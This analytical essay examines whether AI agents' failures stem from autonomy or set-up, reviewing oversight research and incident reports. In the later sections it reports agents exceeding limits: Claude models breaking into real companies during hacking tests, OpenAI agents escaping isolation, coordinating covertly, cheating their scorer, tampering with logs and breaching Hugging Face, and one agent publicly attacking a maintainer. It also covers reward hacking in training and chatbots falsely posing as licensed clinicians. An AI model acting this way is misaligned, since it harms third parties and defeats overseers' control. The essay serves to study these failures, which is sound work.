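In 2025, Mitchell and Ghosh had called on developers to keep people involved by not building fully autonomous agents. A year later, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argued that keeping people involved does not work well either, at least with agents as companies now build and deploy them. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer." The argument has several steps:

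1. Developers can't test for everything a flexible agent might do, and people miss many errors when they check only the final result. Somebody therefore has to supervise the agent while it is working.
2. To do this well, she must follow its plan, its choice of tools and its stated reasoning, which it produces faster than she can read. She is usually also the user, with work of her own to finish.
3. After a long series of requests for approval, she stops reading them closely. This is known as approval fatigue. Automation bias also inclines her to accept what the agent proposes, especially if she sees its proposal before forming a view of her own.
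4. Meanwhile, because the agent does the work, she gets less practice in the skills she would need to judge it.
5. She is therefore least prepared for the rare, difficult cases in which the agent most needs correcting.

The last step comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add a danger specific to systems trained on human feedback. Suppose an agent can show its user either a full plan that includes a risky step or a smooth summary that leaves it out. To use invented numbers, an alert user might approve the full plan 80% of the time and the summary only 50%, because she asks what is missing. A tired user might approve the full plan 60% of the time and the summary 90%. If developers rewarded whatever users approved, alert users would teach the agent to show its plans in full, and tired users would teach it to leave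 things out. The summaries would then make it even easier to approve without thinking.

Mitchell and colleagues did no experiment of their own, and much of the research they draw on concerns older automation or chatbots. Their evidence on agents comes largely from programmers' reports and early studies of coding. In one study, experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but people take them with human colleagues too. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. That might mean only that people think less hard about an essay when a machine is writing it.

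The argument also combines fatigue and lack of skill, which have different remedies. A tired reviewer may recover overnight, but one who has lost her skill, or never had it, needs practice. The experiments on automation failure fit the worry that people lose track of what a machine is doing, and the colonoscopy study fits the worry about skill. Neither followed people who supervised AI agents for months, as a direct test of the claim would require, so for now the claim describes a plausible tendency.

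Mitchell and colleagues do not think the damage is unavoidable. They propose a long list of remedies, some for developers and others for the organisations that use agents. The remedies affect the agent's autonomy differently:

| Proposed design | How it works | Effect on the agent's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-commitment | The reviewer records her own decision before she sees the agent's | Lower, since the agent has to wait for her |
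| Action gating | The agent stops for explicit verification before a consequential step | Lower at those steps only |
| Batch review | The agent finishes a whole unit of work and then shows all the changes together | Higher than with approval of every action |
| Planted errors | Somebody inserts known mistakes to check whether the reviewer catches them | Unchanged |
| Unaided practice | Experts regularly do the underlying task without AI | Unchanged whenever the agent is in use |
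| Breaks and rotation | Reviewers stop or change tasks before their attention fades | Unchanged |
| Separate roles | The reviewer is someone who does not benefit from approving the work | Unchanged |

If the remedies in the last four rows work, an organisation can protect its overseers' competence without making its agents less autonomous. Batch review might even help by giving an agent more autonomy between reviews, because one careful look at twenty related changes may catch more than twenty hurried approvals. This would count against the claim that harm to overseers simply increases with autonomy. But Mitchell and colleagues have not tested the remedies together on people who supervise agents, so nobody can assume that they work.

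Employers could at least measure how many mistakes reviewers miss by planting some themselves. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 actions a day, five of which contain planted mistakes. If she catches only two, she may be missing more than half of the real mistakes too. Five is too few to be sure, but after a month the employer would have about a hundred results and could see whether she does worse late in the day or after weeks in the job.

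The same records could reduce the reviewer's own autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers might use the data to judge their performance. If a firm measured how long reviewers spent on each approval, for example, some would wait before clicking just to look careful. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike tools that make them think harder, so a company that slows its customers down for their own good could lose them to a competitor.

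Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as it works. In the figures from Claude Code, users do appear to change how they supervise as they gain experience. To find out whether they also supervise better, researchers would have to count the mistakes that users miss.

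Most of these remedies assume that an organisation is in charge. A hospital can rotate its reviewers and plant errors for them to find. The woman with the calendar agent is its only user and overseer, and she benefits whenever she approves something quickly. She could have the agent pause before it declines a family invitation, or plan one week a month herself, but either would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save her.

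## Whether failures of AI agents trace to autonomy or to set-up

Experiments on automation rarely harm anyone, and the researcher controls what changes between trials. Records of real failures include harm, such as AI agents deleting companies' databases and breaking into other firms' computers. But the agents in these records differ in autonomy, design and surroundings all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered.

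In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents, dating from 2016 to June 2026, in which an AI agent already in use failed in its dealings with people. They drew the incidents from two public databases and used the reports to develop 12 types of failure, several of which could apply to one incident. They rated the agent's autonomy as low if the user took part each time the agent contributed something, as in a conversation with a chatbot, and as high if the agent took the lead and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents and high in 242.

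Every type of failure occurred at both low and high autonomy. One type is a lack of control, where users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent. In a low-autonomy case, a smart speaker in Germany played music at full volume at two in the morning while its owner was out, until the police entered his flat and unplugged it. In a high-autonomy case, a coding agent deleted a company founder's database although he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Wang and colleagues infer that lowering an agent's autonomy doesn't prevent failures, though it changes the form they take.

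Their counts show large differences between the two levels for some types and none for others:

| Type of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user asked for | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| People can't tell where information came from or who checked it | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
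| Permission given for one purpose extends to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| The failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Users come to depend on the agent | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

The fifth row is weaker evidence that autonomy matters than it appears, because the result is partly built into the definitions. An agent has high autonomy when its user is not involved at each step, and such a user has fewer chances to stop it. In one case, a coding agent deleted a firm's database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues also warn that the counts describe what journalists and others reported, which may differ from what usually happens.

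### What a list of failures can prove

Wang and colleagues' collection contains no successful uses of agents, so it can't show whether agents with less autonomy fail less often. Similarly, a police file of car crashes may include injuries at both 30 and 70 miles an hour, but it can't show whether driving slowly prevents crashes, because it leaves out the journeys on which nobody crashed.

They concede that finding all 12 types at both levels reflects how they classified failures and is not a claim about agents. Broad types will turn up almost anywhere. For example, their type for failures that nobody can fix covers both a chatbot's false accusation that kept reappearing and an agent's deletion of an entire drive. They also developed the types from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases, and accept that a collection with more autonomous agents might have produced different types.

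The two groups also contain different products from different years. Many of the low-autonomy incidents involve chatbots and smart speakers, while the high-autonomy ones are mostly recent and often involve coding agents. Wang and colleagues hold that the same model, given the same task, can fail differently under different arrangements. This is plausible, but they only propose an experiment to test it. Their ratings also can't show what effect user approval has, because an agent counts as highly autonomous whether its user approves its plan beforehand or sees only a summary afterwards.

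They conclude that failures arise more from an agent's configuration than from the model's competence. By configuration they mean how much the agent does between points of human involvement, whether any of those points comes before a consequential step, and whether people can undo the result. The first of these is close to the definition of system autonomy, so someone who blames autonomy could accept their conclusion, which argues only against blaming the model alone. Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision also makes it hard to separate autonomy from set-up, because if every design decision counts as set-up, autonomy does too.

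Individual incidents are more informative about how safeguards fail. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Amazon's permissions gave Kiro an engineer's access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and it took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Users also often state their limits in the same prompt as the task, as the founder did when he told his coding agent to change nothing. Such a limit works only if the agent follows it, whereas a locked account works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

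### Tests that reached real companies

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models broke into real organisations. The model's task in each was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, had left it with access that neither firm knew about.

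Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional one. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In all four of its runs, the reasoning it wrote while working eventually identified the system as real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026.
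- An unreleased test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, with good reason. Closing the internet connection would have prevented every incident, Claude had been told to attack, and such tests often include realistic details. Anthropic also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems it could attack.

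Some of the models' conduct is harder to excuse. Anthropic explains that when a model recognised a real system and kept going, it took the system to be part of the challenge. But Anthropic describes such reasoning in only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its surroundings. Mythos 5 had tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number so that it could open the account it needed. A human participant in that position would probably have realised that the exercise had gone too far.

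Taking this conduct seriously is compatible with wanting a better set-up. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck argued that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control". He wants the network to block every outside connection by default. His firm sells security products, but the advice is sensible even if models are improving, because a careful model can still be wrong about what environment it is in.

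The incidents are some evidence against the claim that harm depends entirely on deployment context, because all three models had the same false instruction and an open internet connection, but only one stopped. However, the scenarios differed, and Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The small number of incidents also does not show that the models are usually careful, because Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and in many of them it may never have tried.

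### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got round controls meant to keep them offline during a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to agents looking for answers to the test. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages through shared internal software, and used it to pass on discoveries and divide up the work.

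Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for the research organisation METR, and Greenblatt works for another, Redwood Research. Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating and tried to tamper with logs. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the report by Hugging Face, the victim, had earlier given a milder account. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Both accounts can be true, since an agent can cheat without trying to cause damage.

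OpenAI calls the agents' actions misaligned and quotes some of their reasoning. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, but took another agent's "GO" post as permission and went ahead. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, and one called the activity clearly unethical. So agents in much the same context behaved differently, though their tasks differed and they may have worked on them for different lengths of time.

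The set-up mattered as well. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also switched off protections that its customers' systems have. It later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are OpenAI's own measurements, made after the event, but they suggest that the same model can behave very differently in another setting.

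People also missed chances to intervene. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and responders traced the activity to the test, but OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. OpenAI shut down the affected software on 5 July, after an outage, and resumed testing two days later. The agents were online again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings. They weaken the case for human oversight as a complete remedy, because people had the power to stop the agents but did not recognise that they should.

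Conduct and set-up are also hard to separate because OpenAI's training had rewarded some of the conduct. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Probing of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. The conduct therefore resulted partly from people's earlier design decisions, which the staff who ran the test in July could not easily reverse.

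OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. According to The Decoder, METR has asked whether an agent that misbehaves would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. If so, fixing this combination would leave the underlying tendency in place. The outside investigation could not settle this. Greenblatt writes that OpenAI allowed it to cover 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues, in the web version of their report, give a start date of 26 June. Neither period includes May, when the agents started leaving messages.

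### Changing one thing at a time

One way to test what caused a failure is to imagine changing a single condition. The table below considers two changes. In the first, a person has to approve every action, but the set-up stays the same. In the second, the agent is as free to act as before, but the people in charge have set everything up correctly. The last four incidents come from Wang and colleagues' collection. The answers are judgements, since nobody has rerun any of these events.

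| Incident | A person approves every action | The set-up is correct | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Perhaps not prevented at first, because staff also thought the target was fictional | Prevented: the company is out of reach | Intrusion, exposed data |
| Mythos 5 publishes harmful software | Probably prevented: the attempts to buy a phone number look wrong | Prevented: the public site is out of reach | Intrusion |
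| The test model breaks into an application | Uncertain: the reviewer faces thousands of scans of seemingly fictional targets | Prevented: the application is out of reach | Intrusion |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Prevented, if reviewers can keep up with 1,200 agents | Prevented by flawless isolation, and probably by OpenAI's usual safeguards | Intrusion, stolen credentials and code |
| Kiro takes a cloud service offline | Probably prevented | Prevented by narrower permissions | Lost service |
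| A coding agent publishes an attack on a volunteer who rejected its code | Prevented, unless its user approves of the attack | Uncertain: the agent has to post in public to do its job | Pressure on a person |
| An agent removes a stranger from a gym's waiting list | Prevented, if the user sees whose place it is | Prevented if members can change only their own bookings | A lost option |
| A chatbot tells a man with cognitive impairment that it is real and gives him an address; he dies on the way there | Not prevented by his own approval, since he was part of the conversation | Prevented if the chatbot admits what it is | Deception, death |

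A reviewer who shares the agent's false belief is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's staff thought the tests were offline, so the first steps of an attack on a company whose name matched the target's would have looked to them like progress. They could have caught the mistake later if they had read the model's reasoning, which is a reason to require reviewers to do more than click to approve. Requiring approval for every action would also defeat the purpose of these tests, which is to measure what a model can do alone.

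The second change depends on what "correct" means. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, and the agents escaped through flaws that its developers did not know about. Every escape is a failure of set-up by definition if a correct set-up must have no flaws, but some agents will escape from correct set-ups if these only have to meet the standards of their time. OpenAI fell short of even this weaker standard in one respect, because it had better monitoring and did not use it for this test.

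### Choosing one cause

In half of these cases, either change would probably have prevented the harm. People still tend to name one cause. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people treat the normal conditions as background and call the abnormal one the cause. During a famine, a farmer may blame the drought, while an international food agency blames the government for failing to store grain, because the agency expects droughts and thinks governments should prepare for them. Both are right that the famine would not have happened without the condition they name.

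Experts also tend to trace an AI agent's failure to the condition that their own profession could have changed. A security engineer expects an agent in a hacking test to attack whatever it can reach, so the open connection stands out. An alignment researcher expects some test environments to have holes, and is more struck that the agent kept attacking after it recognised a real company. Developers have a further reason to prefer misconfiguration as the explanation, because they can repair it in a week and keep selling the model. Critics who suspect that a company is playing down its product's faults have a reason to look first at what the system did.

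Neither side usually names autonomy as a cause, because agents in these tests normally run without supervision. In other settings, the lack of supervision would stand out first. If a hospital let a student operate alone in her first week, and somebody had also mislabelled the instruments, investigators would ask about the labels, but also why she was alone. If unsupervised agents were as unusual as unsupervised students, the reports on these incidents might have begun by asking why the agents were unsupervised.

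People's sense of what is normal affects whom they blame, but it does not determine which precaution would prevent the most harm. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests, 100 of them have an accidental connection to the internet, and agents attack a real system in 20 of those. If the company prevents 90% of the accidental connections, it can expect two attacks. If it instead trains its agents to attack a tenth as often, it can also expect two. With both measures, it can expect one attack in every 500,000 tests. The original 20 attacks cannot be divided into those caused by the connection and those caused by the agents, because each attack required both an accidental connection and an agent that used it to attack.

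These invented numbers apply only if the two faults are independent, and at OpenAI they were not. Its agents found holes in their environment because they were good at looking for them, and they looked harder when they were stuck. A set-up that is acceptable for one agent can be bad for a more capable one. Users may then have to reduce the more capable agent's autonomy or strengthen its containment to stay as safe as they were.

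### Which incidents harmed human autonomy

The largest incidents are the least informative about human autonomy. Breaking into a company's computers is a serious wrong, and its staff lose time they would rather spend on something else, but they would also lose time to a burst pipe. The agents' deception at OpenAI was mostly aimed at the automatic scoring program rather than at people, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another agent rejected the idea.

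Smaller incidents from the databases bear more directly on the question. The volunteer in the table maintained a piece of software and rejected an agent's contribution because it was AI-generated. The agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Even if he stood by his decision, other maintainers may hesitate to reject such contributions if doing so can bring a public attack. That would reduce their agency by making it riskier to refuse. The agent's autonomy clearly mattered, since its user had asked for code and might well have stopped the post. But a spiteful user could also have had a chatbot write the same post and published it himself.

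In a more trivial case, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card, so he lost the choice of whether to buy them. Nothing had broken, and nobody had attacked the system. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that could only report would have given him a list. He could then have made the decision himself without supervising the search, much as Sally lets her tea robot choose its route but decides when she wants tea.

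Low autonomy gave people less protection against deception. In 63 of the 453 low-autonomy incidents (14%), people did not know that they were dealing with an AI or misunderstood its role, compared with 25 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (10%). On one of Meta's platforms, for example, chatbots that offered therapy claimed to be licensed clinicians and invented licence numbers. Their users read every message and could have left at any time. An approval step would have done little to protect them, because they would still have been relying on the chatbot's false claims when deciding whether to continue.
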